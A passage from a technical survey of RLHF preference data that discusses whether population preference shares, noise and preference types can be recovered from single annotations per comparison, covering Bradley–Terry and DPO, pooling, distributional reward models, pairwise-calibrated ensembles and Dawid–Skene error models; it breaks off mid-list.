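# Recovering population preference distributions from a single annotation per comparison

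## Preference data and what one might recover from it

Preference data record people's choices between responses written by a language model. Developers use these data late in a model's training, once it already writes fluent text, to steer it towards responses people like better. In the simplest form, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. The prompt and its two responses make up a *comparison*, and the annotator's choice is a *label*.

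Most comparisons in the older and best-known datasets have only one label. The label shows that one person preferred response A, but gives no direct evidence of whether nine in ten people would agree or only five. *Pooling* uses labels from other comparisons or other annotators to estimate something about a given comparison. Researchers disagree about how much of the missing information it can recover and when a different kind of data is necessary.

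### From a choice to a trained model

Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset is a typical case. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model about whatever they liked. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one or, in sessions meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Workers also marked how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences, which removed the near-ties, where one would most expect a population to divide, from the training set. They treated the remaining comparisons as binary and weighted them equally.

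The usual next step is to fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability of choice:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected). The language model is then trained further to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

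Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. They started from the fact that the best language model π for a given reward satisfies

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where π(y|x) is the probability of response y after prompt x, π_ref is the starting model, β sets the penalty for drift, and Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out of r_A − r_B. The remaining log-ratios go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the labels train the language model directly.

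Suppose a fraction p of some population would choose A, and the model predicts q. Under both methods, the expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p. With enough labels on a comparison, a flexible model's prediction would therefore converge to p, rather than just indicate which option the majority prefers.

Giving each response a single score limits which splits in preference the model can represent. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these proportions. If each pair comes up equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair.

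### How many labels the common datasets hold

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine responses, then split each ranking into pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that most comparisons received a label from only one contractor because of cost. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *WebGPT* (2021), where each comparison took about ten minutes, the researchers had all labelers complete a shared set of around 100 tasks and measured 73% agreement. This kind of overlap was meant for quality control rather than for surveying opinion.

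In its comparison of open datasets, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists HH as having one annotator per prompt and no breakdown by annotator. HH also draws on a small population. Bai and colleagues found at one point that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of their data. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies ChatGPT's comparison mode, in which users occasionally see two responses to their own query and click on one. This mode draws on far more people, but there is almost no overlap between annotators because each user judges responses to their own query.

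Whether labels are anonymous is separate from how many labels each comparison has. OpenAI attached a worker code to each comparison in its released summarization data, so a reader can group answers by person (*linked labels*) even where a comparison has only one label. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes the more typical practice as collecting comparisons without keeping identifiers (*anonymous labels*), which leaves about one bit of information per person.

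Several newer datasets depart from this pattern. MultiPref, for example, has *repeated labels*, meaning labels from different annotators on the same comparison. Two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers labeled each comparison (*ResponseRank*, 2025).

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Labels per comparison | Labels per annotator | Linked? | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1 | unknown | no | Zhang and colleagues |
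| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 | median 19 | yes | Zhang and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | median 67 | yes | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 227 | 4 | mean about 184 | yes | *ResponseRank* |

The two datasets also differ in answer format. PRISM's annotators rate every response from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment's pick the best of four. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that this leaves the order of the other three unknown.

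Even when developers pay for repeated labels, they often reduce them to one value per comparison. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) sent each comparison to three to five annotators, who answered on a scale from −3 to 3. They averaged the three most similar answers, then discarded the 10% of comparisons where even those three differed by more than two points and a further 22% where the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 comparisons on which the annotators largely agreed.

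Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, object to this habit. They cite an analysis that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to annotation error alone. HelpSteer2's developers have since released the individual annotations. The *ResponseRank* experiments instead used one of MultiPref's four labels for each comparison, drawn at random, to imitate ordinary training data.

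A dataset with no visible disagreement may still come from people who disagree. In *MixDPO* (2026) the researchers used HH as a relatively homogeneous control case, since it has no subgroup annotations. Yet when Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had two new annotators label each of 720 HH comparisons, the pair gave the same answer only 59% of the time. (They could also answer "no preference"; counting that as compatible with either choice raises the figure to 81%.)

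### Four different targets

"Recovering the population's preferences" can mean at least four things, and a method that delivers one of them may say nothing about the others.

The most modest target is the *preference share* of one comparison, the fraction of a stated population that would choose the first response. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the number of users who choose that response divided by the total number of users. The population must be stated because the share among HH's most prolific workers can differ from the share among a chatbot's users.

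The *spread of shares across a dataset* describes how many comparisons are near-unanimous and how many are evenly split. An agreement rate limits what this spread can be but doesn't determine it. If InstructGPT's 72.6% is treated as agreement on binary choices, it could mean that every comparison divides people about 84 to 16, or that about 45% of comparisons are unanimous and the rest are evenly split. The spread also depends on which responses are offered. Zhang and colleagues found that when language models were asked for four responses, none reflected traditional or survival values in 60–80% of cases. Comparisons among those responses can't show how people would divide over the missing options.

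A share of 60% has two quite different explanations. Perhaps 60% of people would choose A every time and the rest would choose B every time, which is *lasting disagreement*. Or perhaps everyone wavers and chooses A on 60% of occasions, which is *response noise*. Write q for one person's probability of choosing A on a given comparison, so that the share p is the average of q over the population. The variance of a single label then splits exactly in two:

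p(1 − p) = variance of q between people + average of q(1 − q) within people

The first term is lasting disagreement and the second is response noise. Two different annotators agree 52% of the time whether the variation is all lasting disagreement or all noise. Only a *same-annotator repeat*, which gives the same comparison to the same person again, can distinguish these cases. The person always repeats the first answer if the variation is all lasting disagreement, while the two answers match 52% of the time if it is all noise.

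Such repeats are rare, but related evidence suggests that the noise is large. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators also rated each response separately, and the choice implied by a person's ratings matched that person's direct choice only 60% of the time, barely more often than two different people agreed. Part of that mismatch comes from the change of format, since someone can rate two responses equally and still prefer one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared each annotator's scores on similar prompts in PRISM and another dataset, counted gaps of 15 points or more as inconsistent, and found that such gaps were routine among typical annotators. Some of those gaps, though, may reflect real differences between the prompts.

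The most ambitious target is the *type distribution*, which records how common each preference type is. A *preference type* is a stable pattern that a person brings to every comparison. Ge and colleagues write it as a vector of weights θ, and the person's utility for a response is the inner product of θ and a vector describing the prompt and response. The type distribution contains information that shares leave out. Suppose half the population prefers the shorter answer in one comparison and half prefers the warmer answer in another. These 50% shares could come from two camps, if the same people hold both preferences, or from four equal groups, if the two preferences are independent.

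What needs to be recovered depends on the use. Training one model for the average person requires the least information. Ge and colleagues prove that, under their linear model, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Flagging contested prompts requires the share of people who prefer each response in each comparison. To flag prompts where people hold conflicting views, rather than ones where they find the choice hard, a developer also needs to separate lasting disagreement from noise. For planning, a developer can use the spread of these shares across comparisons to estimate how many prompts will be contested.

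Personalization requires the type distribution and a few answers from the new user to locate that person within it. Protecting minorities usually requires the type distribution too, because a group that loses every comparison has a stronger complaint than people who each lose occasionally, and shares alone cannot distinguish these cases. If developers already know the groups, they can measure each group's preferences directly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) starts from known personas and divides a shared feedback budget among them according to explicit welfare priorities.

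### Identifiability

A quantity is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it. This requires that any two different values of the quantity produce data with different frequencies.

Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to both responses' reward scores leaves every difference r_A − r_B unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues note that no number of comparisons can reveal this amount, but they prove that it doesn't affect the best language model either, so the ambiguity is harmless. The ambiguity between the two explanations for a 60% share is more troublesome. A million strangers answering once each would produce 60% under both, so a developer who wants to know whether people truly disagree would learn no more from them than from the first thousand.

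Having too little data is a separate problem. Ten people's labels on one comparison give a poor estimate of the share of the population that prefers each option. If the population splits evenly, ten labels will come out 7–3 or more lopsided about a third of the time. But the share is identifiable from labels of this kind, so enough of them will give an accurate estimate.

Identifiability also depends on assumptions. Without any, one label per comparison cannot determine the share of the population that prefers a given option in a particular comparison. If we assume that similar comparisons have similar shares, an unlimited supply of single labels on ever closer neighbours determines it.

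### Twelve thousand labels, three ways

An example makes the difference between these kinds of data concrete. A developer can afford 12,000 labels and considers three layouts.

| Layout | Comparisons | Who answers | Pairs of labels from one known person | Pairs of labels on one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 12,000 | unknown, one label per comparison | 0 | 0 |
| Linked | the same 12,000 | 300 identified annotators, 40 comparisons each | 234,000 | 0 |
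| Repeated | 1,200 | ten different people per comparison, no identifiers | 0 | 54,000 |

HH resembles the anonymous layout, PRISM resembles the linked layout, and MultiPref resembles the repeated layout but also keeps identifiers. The three layouts have the same number of labels but may differ in cost.

The repeated layout gives a rough share for each of 1,200 comparisons and direct evidence about the spread, but it covers a tenth as many prompts as the other two. The linked layout shows which answers go together in the same person, which can be used to estimate a type distribution, but no two people answer the same comparison. The anonymous layout has neither repeated comparisons nor answers linked by person, so any estimate of division from it depends on assumptions that connect one comparison with another. No annotator answers the same comparison twice in any of the three layouts.

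### The rival views

Researchers who pool across comparisons treat the reward model's predicted probability as an estimate of the share of people who prefer a response. This probability moves towards 50% when similar comparisons have conflicting labels. Bai and colleagues provided some support for this approach by finding that models trained only on helpfulness data were well calibrated, so responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. However, calibration is measured by averaging over many comparisons, so a well-calibrated model can still get the share for each individual comparison wrong.

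The annotator-error view assumes that one response really is better, that annotators perceive this imperfectly, and that conflicting labels mainly show who is reliable. Wang and colleagues' filtering follows this logic. Hierarchical modellers don't choose between the views in advance. They give each comparison and each annotator its own parameters, assume that each set of parameters comes from a common distribution, and estimate from the data how much of the variation comes from each source. Others learn an embedding for each annotator, a vector of numbers inferred from that person's answers, and treat the collection of vectors as an estimate of the type distribution.

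The sceptics' objection is strongest when each comparison has a single, anonymous label. Populations with different distributions of preferences can produce identical choices. When they do, any estimate of how people differ comes from the modeller's assumptions and would be the same whichever population had answered.

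## Pooling across similar comparisons

The best argument for pooling is that ordinary reward-model training already aims at preference shares, even when every comparison has a single label. Picture each label as the result of two random draws: first a comparison x, then one person from the population, who chooses. Write p(x) for the preference share and q(x) for the model's predicted probability of A. The expected log loss on one comparison is lowest at q = p, because its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / [q(1 − q)], which is negative below p and positive above it. Averaging over comparisons as well gives

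expected loss = average of H(p(x)) + average of KL(p(x) ‖ q(x))

Here H is the entropy, the loss that remains even with perfect predictions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting q when the share is p. The model affects only the KL term, which falls to zero when q(x) = p(x) for essentially every comparison. None of this requires a second label on any comparison. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the reward-model objective in this form.

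The same decomposition lets a developer choose between models using single labels that neither model trained on. On a comparison with a share of 0.70, the expected loss is 0.611 for a prediction of 0.70, 0.693 for 0.50 and 1.389 for 0.99, so overconfidence can raise the loss sharply. Because the entropy term is the same for every model, a model with a lower expected loss has predictions that are closer to the true shares on average, as measured by KL divergence. The developer can't tell how close, though, because the entropy term is unknown.

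Pooling depends on two conditions. First, the annotator must be a random draw from the population, regardless of the comparison. In ChatGPT's comparison mode, users judge responses to their own queries, so single labels estimate the share who prefer a response among people who ask that sort of question. Second, with finite data, the network must treat similar comparisons alike, so that conflicting labels offset each other and predictions settle at intermediate values. If a comparison appears once in training and its annotator chose A, predicting 100% for A minimises the training loss on it, and a network that memorises its training set will move towards that prediction.

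### Neighbours in place of repeats

Imagine 50 prompts in which someone asks for feedback on a short story. In each, response A is blunt, response B is gentle, and one person has chosen between them. If 34 of the 50 chose A, the pooled estimate of the share is 0.68, with a standard error of

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 50) ≈ 0.066

and a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.81. Fifty people answering one of these comparisons would produce the same arithmetic. If all 50 comparisons have the same share, neighbours are perfect substitutes for repeats, and the developer learns about 50 prompts for the price of one. A reward model does something similar without anyone listing the neighbours, since its scores depend on features that many responses have in common.

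Now suppose that half the stories are drafts for a competition, where 90% of people prefer the blunt response, and half are bedtime stories for the writer's children, where only 46% do. The expected number of labels for A is still 34. The estimate of 0.68 matches the average preference across comparisons but is off by 0.22 for each one. Adding more prompts of both kinds shrinks the standard error but doesn't reduce this 0.22 error.

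The labels by themselves give no warning. If chance decides which kind of story each prompt contains, the 50 labels have exactly the same distribution as they would if every share were 0.68. (A second person's label on each comparison would help: two people would agree 56% of the time if every share were 0.68, and 66% of the time in the mixed case.)

A model that can tell a competition entry from a bedtime story by the prompt can learn a separate share for each, given enough labels. The disagreement about pooling is therefore about whether the model's features track whatever changes the shares, and how much data the model needs to use those features.

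That amount can be very large. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) gives the standard rate for nearest-neighbour estimates. If the share changes at a bounded rate as the features change, the average error shrinks like n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of labels and d the number of features. Halving the error takes 8 times as many labels with one feature and about 4,000 times as many with ten. The rate can be much better if the data vary along only a few directions, however many features there are. Pooling based on a language model's internal representations, which have thousands of dimensions, needs something like this to hold.

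### Calibrated and still wrong

Predicting 0.68 for all the story prompts is perfectly calibrated in both versions of the example, since 68% of labels go to A either way. Expected squared error, a common alternative to log loss, splits into parts that show what calibration misses:

| When the prediction is always 0.68 | Every share is 0.68 | Half are 0.90, half 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among people's answers to one comparison, average p(1 − p) | 0.2176 | 0.1692 |
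| Grouping loss | 0 | 0.0484 |
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0 |
| Expected squared error | 0.2176 | 0.2176 |

The grouping loss is the variance of the true shares among comparisons that receive the same prediction. A developer with one label per comparison can estimate the bottom row and the calibration loss, but can't divide the remainder between the top two rows without further assumptions.

High accuracy doesn't make the inference valid either. *Beyond calibration* (2022) gives an example of a classifier that is calibrated and as accurate as possible, yet whose scores differ from the true probabilities everywhere. The same would happen in the story example if the two shares were 0.90 and 0.54. A constant prediction of 0.72 would be calibrated and would match the majority's choice every time, but it would be off by 0.18 for each share.

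Single labels can still expose some of these errors. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) takes answers to which a language model assigns the same confidence score, divides them into subgroups and compares their error rates. The same check works for preferences. If the comparisons predicted at 0.68 have different label rates for long and short prompts, that difference gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. The loss may be larger, since the shares might also differ between subgroups that nobody checked.

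Comparing models that disagree can help find such a line. Suppose one model predicts 0.68 throughout and another predicts 0.90 for competition entries and 0.46 for bedtime stories. The labels on the competition entries will soon show that the first model is wrong there. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses the fact that two forecasters who often give different probabilities cannot both be right, and enough outcomes will show it. But two models that agree may both be wrong. The paper notes that data do not uniquely determine individual probabilities, and that even forecasts calibrated on many overlapping subsets at once need not be unique. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) points out that no finite dataset can confirm that a deterministic forecaster is right about each input, because each input usually appears at most once in the data.

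### What Barber proved

Barber's theorem turns this difficulty into a limit on confidence intervals. In the language of preferences, its conditions are as follows.

- The n labelled comparisons and one new comparison are independent draws from the same distribution P. Each consists of a feature vector and a binary label.
- A procedure uses the n labelled comparisons to produce an interval for the share of the new one.
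- The interval contains the true share with probability at least 1 − α for every possible distribution P. This probability averages over the training data and the new comparison, so the interval may do badly on particular comparisons.

For any procedure that meets these conditions, and any P that gives zero probability to each individual feature vector, the expected length of the interval has a lower bound that depends on α and the distribution of the true shares, but not on n. If every comparison has the same share, and α is below t, the smaller of that share and its complement, the bound is 1 − α/(2t). A 90% interval must therefore be at least 0.84 long on average when every share is 0.68, and 0.90 when every share is 0.50. A procedure that uses no data can match the second figure by reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 with probability 0.9 and an empty interval otherwise.

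The reason is that no comparison repeats. If people split evenly over every comparison, the data look the same as if everyone agreed on each comparison but the winner varied with no pattern. An interval that is valid for all distributions must allow for both possibilities. Barber shows that such an interval must cover the label itself, a 0 or a 1, with probability at least 1 − α, and notes a closely related 2005 result by Vovk and colleagues.

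This result limits only the guarantees that can be made without assumptions. Nearest-neighbour estimates still converge if shares vary smoothly, but the developer can't use the data to verify that smoothness, so an interval that is valid for all distributions stays wide even when the true shares are smooth. The theorem also doesn't cover data in which the same feature vector is labelled more than once. Text is discrete, so each comparison has a positive probability of repeating, but this matters little when the possible comparisons vastly outnumber the labels.

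Barber calls the error from pooling "blur" and defines it as the average absolute gap between a comparison's own share and its pool's average share. In the story example, blur is zero when all the shares are equal and 0.22 in the mixed case.

### Choosing what to pool

Older work used the labels themselves to look for low-blur pools. Label distribution learning trains a model to predict how labels spread over the options for each item, instead of a single correct answer. In 2019, Liu, Homan and colleagues extended this to items whose labels are a small sample from a larger population. They clustered items with similar label distributions and gave every item in a cluster the cluster's combined distribution, assuming that a task has only a few distinct interpretations. *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning* (Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan, 2020) replaced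 the clusters with neighbourhoods, which suit opinion that varies smoothly rather than in clumps. Each item pools its labels with those of all items whose label distributions lie within a chosen KL divergence of its own.

Weerasooriya and colleagues report large gains, but they scored the networks against the pooled distributions. In one task, annotators judged whose point of view a tweet about work expressed. A network trained on the raw label distributions had an average KL divergence of 1.088 from its targets. Clustering reduced this to 0.265 at best, and neighbourhood pooling reduced it to 0.021. The median pool for the 0.021 result held 967 of the 1,000 training tweets, so nearly every tweet had the same target. That target is easy to predict, whether or not it is right for any particular tweet.

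More importantly, the method doesn't work with single labels, because it finds neighbours by comparing label distributions. The tweets had ten labels each, and the photographs in the other datasets had ten or 23. With one label per comparison, every distribution is either 100% A or 100% B. The nearest neighbours of a comparison where A won are all the other comparisons where A won, so the pooled share for A is 100%. Similarity would have to come from the text instead, as it does in a reward model.

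Padmakumar and colleagues get the missing judgments from a language model. For each comparison in four preference datasets, they sampled ten choices from Llama-3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with settings meant to imitate the variety of a group of annotators. They turned the ten choices into a margin m, which is 1 if all ten agree and 0 if they split five to five. The reward model then trains on the original human label with the loss

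−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula's logistic function. A large margin means that the chosen response has to win by more.

To test the model, they asked three annotators to guess how ten people would split on each of 150 comparisons from six datasets. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these guesses rose from 0.572 to 0.626. It rose from 0.472 to 0.658 on PRISM, which was not used in training, but fell slightly on two of the four training datasets. With 25 comparisons per dataset, differences of this size are suggestive at best, and the targets are guessed rather than measured shares.

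Adding a margin breaks the property that made log loss attractive, which is that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the true share. If the true share is 0.90 and the margin is 1, the expected loss is lowest at a score difference that implies 96%. The margin also ignores which response the synthetic judges preferred. When all ten disagree with the one human label, training pushes harder towards the human's choice, even though the disagreement suggests that the human holds a minority view. And the spread among samples from a language model reflects that model's own uncertainty, which may have little to do with how people divide. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for using language models this way is mixed, and they offer the method for cases where collecting more human labels is too expensive.

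### When one score per response is too few

So far the argument has assumed that the model can represent the true shares. A Bradley–Terry reward model often can't, even if every individual in the population follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove this by comparing choices around a cycle of three responses. The idea is easiest to see with odds. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A beating B are exp(r_A − r_B), so

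odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

Averaging two groups' choice probabilities generally breaks this relation. Suppose half the population gives A, B and C scores of 4, 0 and 0, and the other half gives them 4, 4 and 0. Everyone strongly prefers A to C, but the first group rates B equal to C and the second rates it equal to A.

| | First group | Second group | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
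| A over B | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| B over C | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| A over C | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Shares of 74% for the first two pairs correspond to odds of about 2.86 each. A single Bradley–Terry model that matched both would give odds of 8.19 for A over C, or a share of 89%, but the true share is 98%. The size of the misfit depends on how much the groups differ. In Shirali and colleagues' example, the two groups have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. The same calculation there gives 91.9%, compared with a true share of 91.7%.

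The conflict arises only when a prompt has at least three responses, so it is less of a problem for sparse data. If a dataset has only two responses per prompt, a sufficiently flexible reward model can match any share p by setting the score difference to log[p/(1 − p)]. A network that reads both responses together and outputs a probability, without scoring them separately, avoids the constraint, and the log-loss argument still applies to it. The misfit matters when a prompt has many candidate responses, as in InstructGPT's rankings, or when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of many.

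In those cases, the fitted scores are a compromise even with unlimited data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that they rank responses by Borda count, the average probability of beating another response drawn from the set. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with three responses where raising the third one's frequency in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. In tests on real data, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that standard Bradley–Terry reward models, which give each response a single score, fail to account for divergence between annotators.

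Siththaranjan and colleagues respond by giving each response a distribution of scores. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the predicted share is

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version it assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. Training still uses log loss on ordinary anonymous labels. The spread is meant to capture "hidden context", which is anything that affects the choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was or what instructions they had.

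They tested this on HH's helpfulness and harmlessness data by measuring r², the fraction of the variation in scores that the text explains. Under the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but it fell to 0.53 when they mixed the two without saying which was which. This drop indicated that information was missing. The method also proved useful regardless of whether the spread measures opinion. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, under the version with a fixed list of scores, cut this to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

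The spread is a much less reliable estimate of how people divide. The helpfulness data had an r² of 0.89 under the normal version but 0.63 under the other, so hidden context accounts for 11% or 37% of the variation, depending on the assumed shape. The labels don't determine the spread, because the formula predicts the same 84% share for a score gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1 as for a gap of 2 with a combined standard deviation of 2. Chains of comparisons among many responses can narrow the possibilities, but only if one assumes a shape and also assumes that the scores of A and B vary independently, although the same person judges both. The spread also includes response noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the fitted distribution would match the real one.

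### Several reward functions

Another alternative to a single score is to combine several reward functions. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give each function a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The ensemble's predicted share for A is the total weight of the functions that score A above B. They call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if this prediction matches the true share for every comparison, and they measure error by the average squared difference between the two shares. This is much stricter than ordinary calibration because it requires accuracy on each comparison. They prove that the ensemble needn't be large, since on the order of 1/ε functions can bring the average squared difference down to ε.

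In theory, such an ensemble can be trained with only one label per comparison. Halpern and colleagues show that, with n annotators per comparison, the expected squared difference between an ensemble's predicted shares and the observed vote fractions is the ensemble's true error plus a constant, the average of p(1 − p)/n. For a share p of 0.68, the constant is 0.2176 with one annotator and 0.0218 with ten. It is the same for every ensemble, so the ensemble with the lowest expected loss is the most accurate one even at n = 1. As with log loss, single labels can be used to rank the candidates but not to determine how accurate the best one is.

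In practice, their training procedure uses vote fractions, and all four datasets have several judgments per comparison, from an average of 3.5 in HelpSteer2 to ten in PersonalLLM (where the judgments come from models rather than people). Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known shares, so they build theirs greedily. They fit a first reward model to the vote fractions, fit a second to the remaining errors, readjust the weights, and repeat, using up to eight models.

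Ensembles of just two to four functions had lower error on new prompts than any single function that always votes for one side could achieve. That baseline is easy to beat. On a comparison where A's share is 68%, a single function voting for A has a squared error of 0.10, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that predicts 0.68 has none. The experiments show that small ensembles can approximate vote fractions when several votes are available. They don't show how well the procedure would work on single labels, or whether it predicts shares better than one probabilistic model.

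Even a perfect match wouldn't reveal how preferences are distributed in the population. With three responses to one prompt, one population might be split evenly between the rankings A-B-C and C-B-A, and another between B-A-C and C-A-B. Every pair divides both populations 50–50, so an ensemble of two reward functions copied from either population would be perfectly calibrated for both. So would any mixture of the two ensembles, which means there are infinitely many solutions. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any ensemble that matches the shares, since the true one can't be identified from the data without annotator identifiers. But the choice matters if a developer trains one language model per reward function, as they propose. The first ensemble would produce one model that favours A and another that favours C, and neither would favour B, even though half the people in the second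 population do.

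## Treating disagreement as annotator error

Suppose 70% of annotators choose response A. The methods in the previous section treat that figure as a fact about the population. An older line of research, learning from crowds, treats it as evidence that A is the correct answer, in which case the other 30% made a mistake. Its task is to infer the correct answers and the annotators' reliabilities together.

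We could easily estimate each annotator's error rate if we knew the correct answers, or estimate the correct answers by weighting the annotators' votes if we knew their error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both when neither is known, and applied the method to errors in patient records.

### The Dawid–Skene model

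Each annotator j has a *confusion matrix* C_j, whose entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that annotator j gives label k when the correct answer is t. An annotator who is right 90% of the time when A is correct and 70% when B is correct has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). The model also includes π_t, the fraction of comparisons whose correct answer is t. It assumes that each annotator's error rates are the same for every comparison and that annotators err independently of one another.

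The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess about the correct answers, usually the vote shares, and alternates between two steps.

- **Maximization:** estimate C_j(t, k) as the fraction of annotator j's labels that were k among comparisons with correct answer t. Each comparison counts in proportion to its current probability of having that answer. Update π_t to the average of those probabilities.
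- **Expectation:** recompute the probability of each answer, using

P(correct answer is t | labels) ∝ π_t × C_1(t, label 1) × C_2(t, label 2) × …

Suppose three annotators label the same ten comparisons. The table shows five of the comparisons, and the other five are their mirror images, with A and B swapped. This symmetry keeps π at one half and reduces each confusion matrix to a single number, the annotator's accuracy.

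| Labels from annotators 1, 2, 3 | Comparisons | Vote share for A | P(A correct), round 1 | Round 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1 |
| A, A, B | 2 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1 |
| A, B, A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1 |

In the first maximization step, the probabilities that A is correct add up to 5 over all ten comparisons. The five comparisons where annotator 1 chose A contribute 4 of that total, so annotator 1's estimated accuracy is 4/5, or 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.73 for annotator 2 and 0.67 for annotator 3. In the expectation step for the second row, annotator 1's vote multiplies the odds on A by 0.80/0.20 = 4, annotator 2's vote multiplies them by 2.75, and annotator 3's vote for B halves them. The resulting odds are 5.5, a probability of 0.85.

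The last two rows start with the same two-to-one vote but then diverge, because the dissenter in the second row is the least reliable of the three. With more rounds, the accuracies approach 100%, 80% and 60%, and every majority answer becomes certain, even those that started with a two-thirds share.

An opposite solution, in which every correct answer is reversed and the annotators have accuracies of 0%, 20% and 40%, gives the labels the same probability. The algorithm finds the first solution because it starts from the vote shares, which builds in the assumption that the majority is usually right.

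### Training a classifier at the same time

The Dawid–Skene model uses only the labels and ignores what the annotators were looking at. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, added that information. They wanted to train a classifier to recognise malignant lesions in medical images, using the opinions of several radiologists. They replaced the overall rate π with a separate prediction for each image,

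p_i = σ(w · x_i)

where x_i describes the image, w is a vector of learned weights and σ is the logistic function. Write a_i for the probability of the observed labels if the lesion is malignant, and b_i for their probability if it is benign. The expectation step then gives

μ_i = a_i p_i / [a_i p_i + b_i (1 − p_i)]

as the probability of malignancy. The maximization step updates the radiologists' error rates and refits the classifier to the μ_i. In effect, the classifier becomes one more voter.

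Raykar and colleagues tested this on 2,115 regions from mammograms, with two good and three poor simulated radiologists. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores a malignant region above a benign one. It was 0.913 for their method, 0.882 for a classifier trained on majority votes, and 0.915 for one trained on biopsy results. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the corresponding figures were 0.879, 0.828 and 0.909. The biopsies matter because they establish the correct answer independently of anyone's opinion.

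### When each item has one label

Without overlap between annotators, the original algorithm fails at the first step. Each vote share is 0 or 1, so the initial "correct" answers are the labels themselves, and every annotator gets an accuracy of 100%.

A better starting point wouldn't fix this, because with one label per comparison we can observe only how often each annotator chooses A. If A and B are correct equally often and errors are symmetrical, an expert and someone guessing at random both choose A half the time. Having two annotators label the same comparisons isn't enough either. If they agree on 68% of them, both could be 80% accurate, or one could be perfect and the other 68% accurate. Adding a third annotator who overlaps with both gives three agreement rates, which determine the three accuracies if errors are independent and everyone does better than chance.

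Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, replaced the missing overlap with a classifier's predictions. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the raw labels.
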